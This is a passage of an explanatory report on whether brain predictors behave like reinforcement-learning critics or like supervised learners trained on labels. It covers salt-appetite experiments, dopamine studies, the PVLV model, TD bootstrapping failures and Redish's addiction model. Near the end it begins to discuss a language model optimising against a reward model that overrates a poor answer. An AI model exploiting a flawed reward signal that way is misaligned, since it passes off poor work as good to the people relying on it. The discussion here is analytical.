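Dayan and Berridge's explanation of the salt result is that Pavlovian learning can be model-based. A model-based system stores what is likely to follow what, and calculates values from this information when it needs them. For an outcome that follows the cue immediately, the calculation is

V(cue, new state) = Σ P(outcome | cue) × r(outcome, new state)

where r is how good the outcome is in the new state. If the salt lever always brings salt, and salt is now worth 1, the lever's value is 1. The value of the sugar lever stays the same because running short of sodium doesn't change what sugar is worth.

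The hard part is r, because the rats had only unpleasant memories of intense salt. An earlier proposal, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, represents the body's current state with a factor called κ. One version adds the natural logarithm of κ to the learned reward. If the learned reward is −1, a κ of 1 leaves it unchanged and a κ of about 7.4 turns it into +1. But κ has to change the salt lever's value without changing the sugar lever's, so the brain must already know which outcome each lever predicts. Dayan and Berridge therefore regard the formula as a description of the result, and say that nobody has yet worked out the full algorithm.

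Dayan and Berridge suggest the model may be very simple. Pavlov thought that a cue comes to activate some of the brain's sensory response to the outcome. If the lever partly reactivates the response to salt, innate circuits that make salt pleasant when the body needs it could make the lever attractive too. This may not require the neocortex, the large outer part of the cortex. In a 1982 experiment they cite, rats without a neocortex still revalued what they had learned about salt when their bodies ran short of it.

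In practice, this is close to Byrnes's account. Both need a learned forecast specific to salt and innate circuits that set salt's current value. Byrnes objects to calling those circuits part of a model, because they are hardwired rules and a model is something the cortex learns. The findings in rats without a neocortex support the idea that these rules lie deeper in the brain, but they also mean that the forecast of salt can't depend entirely on signals from the neocortex.

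### Remembering which food is coming

An innate rule could distinguish salt from sugar more easily than chocolate-flavoured from plain food pellets, because both kinds of pellet relieve hunger. In *Dopamine projections to the basolateral amygdala drive the encoding of identity-specific reward memories*, Sias, Jafar and colleagues (2024) investigated how rats remember which food a cue predicts.

In one experiment, rats heard two sounds, each followed by a different food. In some of the rats, the researchers used light to suppress the dopamine fibres in the basolateral amygdala for three seconds at each food delivery. These rats still learned to go to the food port when they heard the sounds. Then, with the sounds off, the researchers paired one food with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats refused to eat that food. Afterwards, control rats went to the port less when they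 heard the sound for that food than when they heard the other sound. The rats whose dopamine fibres had been suppressed during learning kept going to the port for both sounds.

In another experiment, rats learned to press one lever for sugar and another for pellets, and separately learned which sound came before each food. A sound made control rats press more on the lever for the food it predicted. Rats whose dopamine fibres had been suppressed during the sound training pressed more on both levers, so the sounds motivated them without guiding them to a particular food.

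Activating the fibres had the opposite effect. The researchers played a new sound together with a light that already predicted the food, which normally blocks learning about the sound. When they activated the fibres at each food delivery, the rats still learned which food the sound predicted.

These results suggest that the brain can learn a cue's general appeal without learning which outcome it predicts. A single cached value could explain the general appeal, but the rats need to remember which food the cue predicts to adjust when only one food becomes repellent. Such a memory is consistent with Grewe and colleagues' finding that the pattern of amygdala activity evoked by a tone comes to resemble the pattern evoked by the shock it predicts.

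The dopamine's role is less clear. In some recordings, as the rats learned, dopamine release in the amygdala decreased in response to the food and increased in response to the sound, which resembles a TD error. But release also rose when the researchers blew air at the rats' faces, which shouldn't happen if the signal is an error for reward alone. In Medical Xpress' *Study finds that dopamine projections to the amygdala contribute to encoding identity-specific reward memories* (2024), Sias says it is unknown whether the signal represents a prediction error, how noticeable an event is, or something else.

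### Why a set of critics would also pass

The salt experiment is strong evidence that a cue carries more than a single cached value, but it doesn't favour label-trained predictors over critics. TD learning can forecast signals other than reward, so a rat could have one critic for saltiness and another for sweetness. Each would learn from its own TD error, with the amount of one taste in place of reward, and the body's needs would set a weight, m, for each forecast:

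value = m_salt × V_salt + m_sugar × V_sugar

Suppose each lever appears two steps before its squirt and γ is 0.9. After training, each critic's forecast is 0.9 at its own lever and zero at the other. If the weights are −1 for salt and 1 for sugar, the salt lever is worth −0.9 and the sugar lever 0.9. When the rat runs short of salt, the salt weight becomes 1. The salt lever's value then rises to 0.9 before the rat tastes salt again, while the sugar lever's value stays the same. Robinson and Berridge found this pattern.

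*Reward Bases* develops a model of this kind, with a separate prediction for each type of reward, and applies it to dopamine recordings. After researchers made a food less valuable to animals, the dopamine response to its lever was lower on the first trial, before the animals had received the food again. Standard TD learning can't explain this. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) also found that letting rats eat until they were full quickly reduced dopamine release at a food cue, without any new pairings of cue and food. These results are less decisive than the salt experiment if the animals had been full before, because they could have learned earlier what food is worth in that state.

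It is also uncertain whether dopamine in the accumbens drives the change in behaviour. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' responses to the taste of salt depended on the animal's sodium balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens didn't reduce salt appetite.

Second-order conditioning could help distinguish a set of critics from a set of label learners. Suppose a well-nourished rat sees a light before the salt lever, and no salt follows. When the rat later runs short of salt, the light should become attractive if the rat has a critic for saltiness, but not if its predictor learns only from the taste.

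Dayan and Berridge review similar experiments with food. When the food lost its value, animals immediately responded less to cues that had come directly before it, but their responses to second-order cues changed less. Neither design explains this well by itself. Predictors trained only on the taste of food wouldn't learn about second-order cues at all, and with a separate critic for each food, those cues should have lost their value too.

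Dayan and Berridge propose that second-order cues become linked directly to the response the animal makes during training. In that case, the animal's own reaction serves as the label. The results would also make sense if a critic for overall value taught the animal about second-order cues, while more specific predictors learned only from the food itself.

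## Can one circuit be both a supervised learner and a critic?

Byrnes proposes that a single circuit learns from a label at some moments and from its own later prediction at others. This is simpler than giving some jobs to critics and others to learners trained only on labels.

### A learning circuit with a switch

Byrnes explains his model with a toy example about digestive enzymes. An animal digests its food faster if it starts making enzymes before it eats. A learning circuit receives the context, which can include anything the rest of the brain represents, such as a smell, a plan or a thought. It outputs a number for how much enzyme to make. When a teaching signal then arrives, the circuit adjusts its connections so that the same context will produce an output closer to that signal next time. Byrnes supposes that the signal comes 0.3 seconds after the output it corrects.

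So far, this is the circuit that makes the golfer flinch. Byrnes adds a hardwired switch in the steering subsystem, which determines where the teaching signal comes from. The switch is usually in defer-to-predictor mode. In this mode, the steering subsystem has no evidence of its own about whether food is coming, so it makes as much enzyme as the predictor's output specifies and sends that output back as the teaching signal. In override mode, it ignores the output and sets both the enzyme level and the teaching signal itself. It overrides the predictor when food is in the mouth and there is too little enzyme, or when it has been making enzyme for a long time without food arriving.

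An override supplies a label, and the circuit learns to produce the right output just before the override. In defer-to-predictor mode, each output becomes the target for the output 0.3 seconds earlier. If the output stays the same, there is no error to learn from. If the smell of food raises the output from 1 to 8, the circuit learns to produce a higher output before the smell arrives.

The second-order fear experiments left open whether the label for a light comes from the rat's freezing at the learned tone that follows it, or directly from the amygdala's prediction. In Byrnes's model, these are the same signal, because the steering subsystem turns the prediction into a command to freeze and sends a copy of that command back as the label.

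### One formula for both modes

Let m be 1 during an override and 0 the rest of the time, and let R be the value that the hardwired circuits set. The circuit's target is then

target = mR + (1 − m)V(next)

The target is R, a pure label, when m is 1, and V(next), the circuit's own later prediction, when m is 0. An ordinary critic's target is r + γV(next), where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The circuit's target matches this if r is mR and γ is 1 − m, so γ is 1 between overrides and 0 at an override. Byrnes's circuit therefore does TD learning that stops at each override and then starts again.

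This is a special case of the general value functions that Sutton and colleagues defined. The signal being summed is always zero, the sum stops at the next override, and the amount added at the end is R. So one circuit can be both a supervised learner and a critic without any unusual mathematics.

The difference from a textbook critic appears when one event follows another. Suppose an event of strength 2 is followed by one of strength 5, and then nothing more happens.

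| Rule | Prediction before the first event | Prediction before the second event |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 2 | 5 |
| Sum without discounting | 7 | 5 |
| Sum with γ = 0.9 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Partial switch, m = 0.8 at each event | 2.4 | 4 |

Byrnes doubts that the brain has an all-or-nothing switch and expects something more like a weighted average, as in the last row. The formula still describes TD learning in that case, with a discount factor of 0.2 at each event.

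The switch rule and the summation rule give the same result when each episode has only one event. Byrnes's example is AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go and received 1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. The summation rule assigns every earlier move a reward of zero, while the switch rule assigns those moves no reward value at all, but the program would learn the same thing either way.

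Without discounting, the switch also makes the same prediction however far away a single event is. In the earlier example with four moments before a reaction of strength 1, all four predictions would settle at 1. A supervised learner with hindsight labels reaches the same values, but it raises all four together, whereas the switch raises them over several trials, working backward from the reaction. Byrnes leaves out discounting for simplicity and thinks the brain may use some.

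### Why one lunch may be enough

The slow backward spread of predictions is a serious problem for TD learning over long periods. People plan vacations a month ahead. If a prediction moves back 0.3 seconds per trial, it would take roughly ten million vacations to move back a month.

Byrnes answers that some of the context lasts. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active when a person boards the bus to a restaurant, and still active ten minutes later at the first bite. The circuit computes its output from the context, so the same context produces the same output. If the circuit learns from the first bite to respond to that thought with more enzyme, its output will be higher throughout the next ride. A reader asked why the circuit would ever predict more than 0.3 seconds ahead, and Byrnes replied that it can't correct its output just before the bite without also correcting it four minutes earlier.

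The switch is important because a missing label has a different effect from a label of zero. Ten minutes contain 2,000 steps of 0.3 seconds. Suppose the last step is labelled 10 and the others zero. A learner that minimises squared error, given the same context throughout, would settle at 10/2,000, or 0.005, and would hardly prepare for lunch. If the circuit is instead in defer-to-predictor mode for the other 1,999 steps, those steps produce no error because the output is its own target, and the circuit settles at 10.

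This explains fast learning well, but it leaves only a small role for the critic's bootstrapping. When the context is constant, the circuit learns only from overrides, exactly as a supervised learner would if it received no teaching signal between labels. Bootstrapping makes a difference only when the context changes without an override, for example when the person finds the restaurant closed. The output then drops, and the circuit learns from the drop about whatever came before. Byrnes thinks that predictions rarely move backward one step at a time in animals, although Amo and colleagues found conditions in which dopamine responses shift gradually in mice.

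Some changes of context shouldn't teach the circuit anything. Suppose a student is wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation when a phone alarm reminds her of an appointment. Her feelings about the appointment have no bearing on the square root, but TD learning would use them to correct her assessment of that step. In June 2026, Byrnes added a mechanism that briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments, calling the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages". He attributes the outages to pauses in the firing of certain cells in the striatum. The addition is sensible, but it makes the model harder to refute, since a pause could explain why expected learning failed to appear.

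### Does a longer pain count for more?

Byrnes uses the same circuit to explain motivation. Someone who feels cold thinks of a sweater and spends half a minute going upstairs to get it. The pleasure of putting it on overrides the learning circuit's prediction. Until then, the steering subsystem receives no evidence of anything good, so it uses that prediction, which is positive. Byrnes calls the resulting signal valence. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he describes it as a mixture of a reward function and a value function, and says that a thought continues if its valence is positive and is discarded if it is negative.

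A critic's steady output adds almost nothing to the TD error that trains an actor. But steady positive valence keeps the person climbing the stairs, so in this respect the output of Byrnes's circuit works more like a reward model's than a critic's.

The labels for valence come from outside the valence predictor, but they sometimes depend on what the brain has learned. A person lying alone in bed can think of something funny, laugh and enjoy laughing. The pleasure is an override, but learned predictions caused the laughter. Similarly, in Byrnes's account of the salt experiment, the steering subsystem overrides a bad valence guess because another learned predictor forecasts salt.

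Byrnes's main evidence that valence follows the switch rule comes from stubbing his toe. Sometimes it hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he couldn't say which was which. He connects this to the peak-end rule, according to which people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, each of 32 volunteers held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for a minute. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for a minute, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

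Suppose the pain was 8 per second for the first minute and averaged 6 per second over the extra 30 seconds. The totals are 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one, so a critic that added up pain would prefer the short trial. A strict prediction of the next override doesn't explain the result either, because both trials start with the same pain.

The switch explains the volunteers' preference better if the context, such as the thought "my left hand is in the cold water", stays active throughout the trial, because every second of pain then trains the same prediction. A slow learner would end up near the average pain, which is 8 for the short trial and about 7.3 for the long one. A fast learner would end up closer to the most recent pain, which was milder in the long trial. Both would therefore predict less pain for the long trial, but the learning rule doesn't give the worst moment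 the extra weight that the peak-end rule requires. The volunteers also made a deliberate choice from memory, which may not have depended on these circuits.

In recordings of monkeys doing a multi-step reward task, however, dopamine responses matched a discounted sum of future rewards. So at least for some rewards, the brain does seem to add up the rewards it expects. These recordings are better evidence about the predictors than people's memories of pain are, because dopamine probably helps to train the predictors.

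Byrnes concedes that either rule can imitate the other if the reward is allowed to depend on the prediction. A summing critic behaves like the switch if its reward at each override is

r = R − V(next)

In the example with events of 2 and 5, a summing critic matches the switch if the reward at the first event is 2 − 5 = −3, because adding the next prediction of 5 gives 2. Conversely, a switch that always overrides behaves like a summing critic if R is set to r + γV(next). Experiments on pain can therefore favour one rule over the other only if we assume that the reward depends on the event alone.

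Because a critic sums future rewards, it also helps an animal avoid pleasures that have terrible consequences. Byrnes imagines a jelly bean that tastes good but will cause a monster to bite his arm off tomorrow. The next override after eating it would be pleasant, so the switch rule seems to favor eating it. He replies that he would think about tomorrow before eating, and that this thought would make the whole plan seem bad. This is plausible for a person, but it relies on the thought, instead of the predictor, to combine the consequences. An animal that didn't think about the later harm would need some other protection.

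### When the output changes the label

In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader objected that the circuit isn't really predicting the next override, because its output affects which override comes next. Suppose an animal last ate an hour ago and is making enzyme at rate 1 on a scale of 0 to 10. The next override will probably be a 10, when the animal eats and needs more enzyme. The steering subsystem will send a 0 only if the circuit makes too much enzyme before then. So a low output can be right for the body and still poorly predict the next override. The reader suggested the circuit might be better described as part of a control system.

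Byrnes replied that his claim concerns the output the circuit eventually settles on. He gave an example with a constant context:

| Output | Overrides to 0 | Overrides to 10 | Average override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 90% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1.8 | 85% | 15% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 | 83% | 17% | 1.7 |

At an output of 2, the average override is only 1, so learning lowers the output. The steering subsystem then stops production less often, which raises the average override. The output reaches a fixed point at 1.7, where it equals the average override it helps cause and learning no longer raises or lowers it.

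Byrnes compared a prediction that affects its own outcome to the probability you give a sentence that is true if that probability is below 50%. A forecaster who keeps correcting the probability will end up at 50%. Byrnes also accepted that "prediction" usually suggests a forecast of something independent of the forecaster, and said his text needed to make the difference clear.

The reply shows that the mathematics holds, but the reader's objection to the word has some merit. At the fixed point, we can't infer from an output of 1.7 how likely the animal is to eat soon, because the rate of overrides also depends on the output. A circuit could also have a fixed point that carries no information about the world. For example, if every override repeated the current output, any output would count as correct.

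A golfer's flinch doesn't raise this problem if the ball hits whether or not the golfer flinches. The circuit then gets a label whatever it predicts, as does a reward model trained on rankings that people have already made. In the enzyme example, the steering subsystem mainly intervenes when the output is wrong, so the circuit gets fewer labels when it is right. How closely one of Byrnes's predictors resembles a reward model may therefore depend on which reaction it predicts.

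### Where the circuit might be

Byrnes places the learning circuits among the spiny neurons of what he calls the extended striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, part of the amygdala and a nearby region called the lateral septum. He thinks most of the extended striatum serves the valence guess or similar guesses for narrower reinforcement-learning systems, such as one for motor control, while smaller areas contain dozens to hundreds of predictors for particular reactions, such as freezing, goosebumps or the release of a stress hormone. The genome would connect each predictor to its own targets in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and the predictor would receive a dopamine signal back, often from the same targets. Everyone would have a goosebumps predictor in roughly the same place, but different experiences would activate it in different people.

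Byrnes cites some suggestive findings. Lischinsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins respond in very different circumstances and connect to different cells. Certain dopamine neurons also fire in bursts when something bad happens, and four of the five regions they seem to train are where he expects to find predictors of particular reactions. This would make sense if a mouse's brain sends a positive error to its freezing predictor when the mouse freezes in terror.

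Byrnes says he doesn't have very solid evidence for this anatomy, and he has revised it several times since 2022. The findings support an array of specialised circuits, but they don't show the hypothalamus or brainstem returning a prediction as its own target. He also leaves open whether dopamine carries the teaching signal or the error. The difference doesn't matter for his purposes, but it would matter to anyone recording from the neurons, because if a prediction stays at 0.8 in defer-to-predictor mode, the teaching signal is 0.8 and the error is zero.

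### Separate learners for rewards and cues

In the earlier *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes suggested that the brain uses a supervised loop to predict upcoming reward, and needs this prediction to compute a reward prediction error. He took the idea from a model by Randall O'Reilly's group that explains the dopamine recordings without TD learning.

O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007), in *PVLV*, divide the work between a system for primary value, meaning rewards such as food, and one for learned value, meaning cues that come with those rewards. The primary system learns an expectation of reward, P, and subtracts it from the reward that arrives:

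error at the reward = r − P

The learned-value system attaches a value, L, to each cue. Its target is the reward itself:

new L = L + α(r − L)

This second rule applies only when a reward is present or expected. If it applied all the time, the cue would usually come with a reward of zero and would lose its value. Like Byrnes's defer-to-predictor mode, the restriction prevents the absence of a reward from counting as a label of zero.

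Suppose a tone stays on until a drop of juice worth 1 arrives, and both learning rates are 0.5. After one trial, P and L are both 0.5. On the second trial, there is a dopamine burst of 0.5 at the tone, driven by L, and another of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the juice. After many trials, the burst at the tone approaches 1 and the burst at the juice disappears. This reproduces the pattern that Schultz's group found in monkeys, although both systems learn only from juice. (A slower component that eventually weakens the response to very familiar cues is left out here.)

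O'Reilly and colleagues assign P to cells in the ventral striatum that inhibit dopamine neurons, and L to the central amygdala, which excites those neurons. The reward signal comes from the lateral hypothalamus. In this model, both predictors compared in this report are supervised learners, and their combined output looks like a TD error.

The model requires input from other parts of the brain. The ventral striatum needs a signal, perhaps from the cerebellum, for when the juice is due. If the tone ends before the juice arrives, another part of the brain has to hold the tone in memory, because the amygdala can learn only about cues that are active when the reward comes. This fits evidence that animals need the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex to learn across such a gap, but not when the cue and reward overlap.

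PVLV's advantage is that it doesn't need a reliable chain of events between cue and reward. O'Reilly and colleagues simulated a cue followed by a random number of distracting events, up to 12, with a reward on as few as 10% of trials. PVLV still learned to produce a burst at the cue, while a TD learner failed with long delays and unlikely rewards. However, the TD learner had no eligibility traces, which would have helped it bridge the gaps, and O'Reilly and colleagues accept that a better version of TD could do better.

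*Timing and expectation of reward* criticises PVLV for saying little about how the timing signal adapts to different delays. It also notes that in PVLV an early reward should still cause a burst, though a weaker one. This prediction may be correct, since Mollick and colleagues cite recordings in which bursts were larger the earlier the reward came.

The effects of damage to the ventral striatum are a bigger problem for the model. It implies that, after such damage, dopamine neurons would respond to every reward as if it were unpredicted. But Takahashi and colleagues' partial lesions removed only the neurons' sensitivity to timing, which suggests that the expectation of how much reward is coming depends at least partly on other brain areas.

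### How PVLV handles second-order conditioning

In the 2007 model, a learned cue cannot train the central amygdala. If the burst at the tone could raise the tone's value, the tone would cause a larger burst next time, and its value would keep rising. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore place second-order learning elsewhere, in the cortex or the basolateral amygdala. There, the burst would strengthen links from an earlier light to the tone, or from the light to the animal's response. They cite a 1996 lesion study in which second-order conditioning depended on the basolateral but not the central amygdala.

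They also predict that third-order conditioning, in which the second-order cue trains another cue, should be weak or absent, whereas simple TD learning treats each extra cue the same way. They found almost no published work on the question, and what they found suggested that the effect was weak at best. This is thin evidence, because a TD learner's predictions would also be fading by then if the reward no longer came.

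O'Reilly and colleagues used only links between cues in their simulation, so the light worked by bringing the tone to mind. They acknowledged that this probably isn't the main route in animals. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) gives evidence for this. A second-order cue could act as a reward for rats, as could a cue that had come directly before a reward, but a preconditioned cue, which rats had linked to another cue before that other cue was paired with reward, could not. If second-order cues worked only by bringing another cue to mind, preconditioned cues should have acted as rewards too. So the second-order cue seems to have gained a value of its own, as it would in a critic.

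By 2020, O'Reilly's group had changed the rule. Mollick and colleagues use evidence that a cue must come at least 50 to 100 milliseconds before an event for an animal to learn the connection. A dopamine burst therefore arrives too early to strengthen the cue that caused it, but it can still strengthen an earlier cue. Because this removes the runaway loop, they let dopamine train the basolateral amygdala, where second-order conditioning can then happen. The basolateral amygdala learns which outcome a cue predicts, and the central amygdala compares the evidence for and against that outcome before driving a burst.

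PVLV still has no TD chain, and its prefrontal cortex maintains a representation of an expected outcome until the outcome arrives. But once a learned cue can train the amygdala about an earlier cue, part of the amygdala's teaching signal comes from what it has already learned, which is bootstrapping by the definition used here. The revised model therefore resembles Byrnes's more than the original did, because the amygdala in both learns from innate events and from its own predictions.

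One learned circuit could also train another without learning from itself. *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila* attributes this kind of learning in fruit flies to a hierarchy of dopamine circuits.

### Forecasts that trigger fixed responses

An innate reaction doesn't have to supply the label for the prediction that triggers it. *Safety out of control* describes the standard alternative, in which TD learning estimates long-run reward and those estimates elicit innate behaviour. Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton built a similar robot in *Prediction Driven Behavior* (2014). It used TD learning to forecast an event, and a high enough forecast triggered a preprogrammed response.

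In one experiment, the robot learned to predict when too much current would flow through its motors, and switched them off before it happened. In another, it learned to predict a person's request and started moving early. The benefits were visible within two and a half minutes of learning. As in Pavlovian conditioning, the prediction changed while the response stayed fixed. The robot wasn't trying different responses to see which earned the most reward.

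The predictor's target here was the event, such as excess current, whereas in Byrnes's model it is the strength of the reaction. A robot that always switched off in time would also prevent the event that would confirm its forecast, so the problem that Byrnes's reader raised isn't unique to his circuit. The experiments don't establish what the amygdala does, but they show that a predictor can be a critic even if it only triggers a fixed defence.

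### Experiments that would separate the models

The summation rule is the easiest to test. A researcher could teach monkeys that cue A comes before a small drop of juice (2 units) and that cue B then comes before a large one (5 units), with each cue ending when its drop arrives. Once the monkeys had learned this, the researcher would shrink the second drop to 1 unit. For a critic that adds up future rewards without discounting, the prediction at cue A should fall from 7 to 3. Under Byrnes's switch, or under the 2007 version of PVLV, it should stay at 2. The researcher would need to record from the ventral striatum and amygdala as well as from dopamine neurons, since different regions might follow different rules.

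A second-order conditioning experiment could test whether a cue has a stored value of its own. Rats would learn that a tone means food, and then that a light comes before the tone. The researcher would play the tone alone until the rats stopped responding to it, then show them the light. Earlier experiments suggest that the rats would still respond to the light, so their behaviour wouldn't settle the question. O'Reilly and colleagues predict that the dopamine burst at the light would disappear along with the response to the tone. In a critic, or in Byrnes's circuit, the light would keep its stored value until the rats had seen it again without the tone or food.

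Neither experiment would show that the steering subsystem returns predictions to the circuits that made them. To test this, researchers could teach rats to fear a tone, then play the tone after a new light, without a shock. During these pairings only, they would silence the brainstem cells that receive the amygdala's command to freeze. The cells would have to recover before the light was tested, so that the rats could freeze. If those cells also provide the teaching signal, as Byrnes's model suggests, the amygdala would receive a target near zero instead of its own prediction, and the rats should learn little or no fear of the light. A critic that sends its prediction to the dopamine neurons by another route would still learn. If the rats froze at the light as much as untreated rats did, the amygdala must have received its target by a route that bypasses those cells.

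## How would each kind of predictor go wrong?

A critic and a supervised learner, which is trained on labels, often learn to make the same predictions, so researchers need unusual experiments to tell them apart. They differ more in how they go wrong. A wrong label misleads a supervised learner about the moments given that label. Because a critic also uses its own predictions as training targets, one wrong prediction can mislead it about everything that came before.

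### When an estimate becomes a target

Bootstrapping spreads mistakes as well as knowledge. If a critic wrongly values a tone that nothing follows, it will also come to value a light that regularly comes before the tone, and then whatever comes before the light. Experience with the tone gradually corrects the first mistake, but the correction then has to spread to the light and to whatever comes before it. A learner trained only on labels could make the same mistake about the tone, but it wouldn't pass the mistake on to the light.

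Some critics also tend to overestimate. Their target is the highest of several estimates, on the assumption that the best available action comes next. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so the target averages 0.5 instead of 0. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this overestimation in 1993. A critic that evaluates only the actions taken avoids it at first, but it can return if the actor favours actions that the critic overrates.

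Bootstrapping is most dangerous when combined with function approximation and off-policy data. Function approximation means that different situations share the same adjustable weights. Off-policy data is experience from behaviour other than the behaviour the critic is evaluating. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the "deadly triad" in their textbook.

In a standard small example, a single weight, w, gives one situation a value of w and the next situation a value of 2w. No reward ever comes, so w should be 0, but suppose it starts at 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the target for the first situation is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, above its current value of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 1.08. This also raises the target, and after 100 such updates w is about 2,200.

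If the critic also learned from visits to the second situation, after which nothing happens, each visit would cut w by 40% and w would shrink to 0. Off-policy data can leave out those visits. A supervised learner wouldn't need them, because its label of 0 doesn't change as w grows.

In 2018, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues looked for this problem in programs that learned to play Atari games. The programs' predictions rarely grew without limit, but in many runs they rose above 100 and so exceeded the largest possible discounted total of rewards. Predictions outside the possible range are a useful sign that a critic is malfunctioning.

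Language-model training with PPO avoids the full triad because its critic learns mostly from the current model's own answers, but bootstrapping can still cause problems in long answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* found that the usual setting of λ, which blends observed rewards with the critic's own predictions, gave the final reward too little influence on earlier tokens. At a λ of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of about 0.6%, so the critic learns mainly from its own estimates, which are poor at the start. Part of the paper's fix, VC-PPO, was to set λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learned from observed total rewards as a supervised learner would, while keeping a lower λ for the policy.

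### A drug effect that no prediction can cancel

For animals, the best-known proposal of a runaway critic concerns addiction. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), started from the fact that food stops producing a TD error once an animal fully expects it. Cocaine, however, raises dopamine through its chemistry, whatever the animal expects. Redish therefore added a drug effect, D, that no prediction can cancel. In a slightly simplified form, his error is

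δ = max[r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D]

The error can never fall below D, so the value of the situation that leads to the drug rises with every dose. Suppose the drug has an ordinary reward of 1, D is 0.2, the learning rate is 0.5 and nothing follows the dose. The table compares this critic with a supervised learner whose label the drug inflates to 1.2.

| Learner | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 10 | Dose 100 |
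|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redish's critic | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.75 | 10.75 |
| Fixed label of 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The label learner levels off because its error falls to zero when its prediction reaches the label. But Redish's critic would also level off, at 1.2, if D were added to the error with no lower limit on the result. The lower limit causes the endless growth, not bootstrapping. A supervised learner's prediction would also grow without end if the learner received a ready-made error, as the amygdala seems to, and a drug kept that error above zero. Bootstrapping spreads the growth, so the street where a person buys the drug gains value along with the drug.

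Redish called unlimited growth "highly unlikely", because the body would probably compensate. In another simulation, where each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, values stayed finite but behaviour was similar.

The model predicts that price should matter less to drug users as their experience grows, and that a trained animal should have a dopamine burst at the drug as well as at the cue. Researchers have observed both bursts in rats, although Redish (2021) notes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that later work found them in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. The model also predicts that drugs won't show blocking, because a drug that always produces an error should keep teaching the animal about new cues.

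Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats in 2007. The rats learned that one cue accompanied cocaine before the researchers added a second cue. The first cue blocked learning about the second, contrary to the prediction. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. On Redish's model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, but the results didn't fit that prediction.

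Redish replies that most animals that take drugs don't become addicted. If only a minority have runaway values, a group average could show normal blocking. This is reasonable, but it means that almost no group average could count against the model unless researchers can identify the vulnerable animals beforehand.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, offer a different reply. They argue that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test, because it slows the removal of dopamine but also makes dopamine neurons fire less. Nicotine increases the brief bursts that are thought to carry the error. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine and measured how much the rats would press a lever to turn on the second cue. The rats given food showed ordinary blocking, with 59% of presses on that lever if an earlier cue had already predicted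 the food and 69% if it hadn't. For the rats given nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%.

The experiment only weakly supports Redish. The difference between food and nicotine wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), and neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue reliably more than chance. Blocking can't show up if the control rats learn little about the cue. The rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue did work for the second, but there were only seven of them. Redish's 2021 account also describes rats that showed blocking for food but not for nicotine, whereas Jaffe and colleagues gave the two rewards to separate groups.

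Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*. They recorded from single dopamine neurons as rats heard one cue for sugar water and another for remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. The two cues produced similar responses in 21 neurons, although the rats would work harder for the opioid. Rats exposed to the opioid had stronger dopamine responses than unexposed rats to the sugar cue, and even to a cue that predicted nothing.

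A second experiment compared water alone with water plus the opioid and again found a general increase. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids make dopamine neurons more excitable overall, instead of adding value to drug cues with each dose. These findings count against Redish's runaway value for opioids, though cocaine might act differently. They don't count against TD learning itself, because the uncancellable D was an extra assumption.

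The results of choice experiments are also hard to explain on the runaway account. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. A minority of rats do choose cocaine. Redish points out that rats often press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, and suggests that the two tests measure different decision systems.

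### Errors that come with the labels

Saccharin also illustrates a different failure. It tastes intensely sweet but contains no usable energy, so the innate circuits that reward sweetness will reward a drink that doesn't feed the animal. A predictor trained on their response would learn to value saccharin, and more training would make it copy the mistake more accurately.

A critic that received the same innate signal as its reward would make this mistake too. The label learner differs in that its error at labeled moments settles at the size of the teacher's error. If the innate circuits stopped responding to saccharin, new labels would correct the label learner's prediction directly, without also having to correct a chain of earlier predictions.

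Labels can also be missing. A fear predictor trained only on shocks would learn nothing from second-order conditioning. Rats do learn from it, so their fear learning doesn't have this gap, at least in its simplest form. Chatbot reward models similarly lack labels for unfinished answers, which is why the ByteDance researchers found them a poor starting point for a critic.

The most studied failure of reward models occurs when another system optimises against them. Suppose a language model can give three answers. The reward model mostly ranks them sensibly, but it overrates the third, which is poor and rarely given. The following numbers are adapted from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026).

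| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
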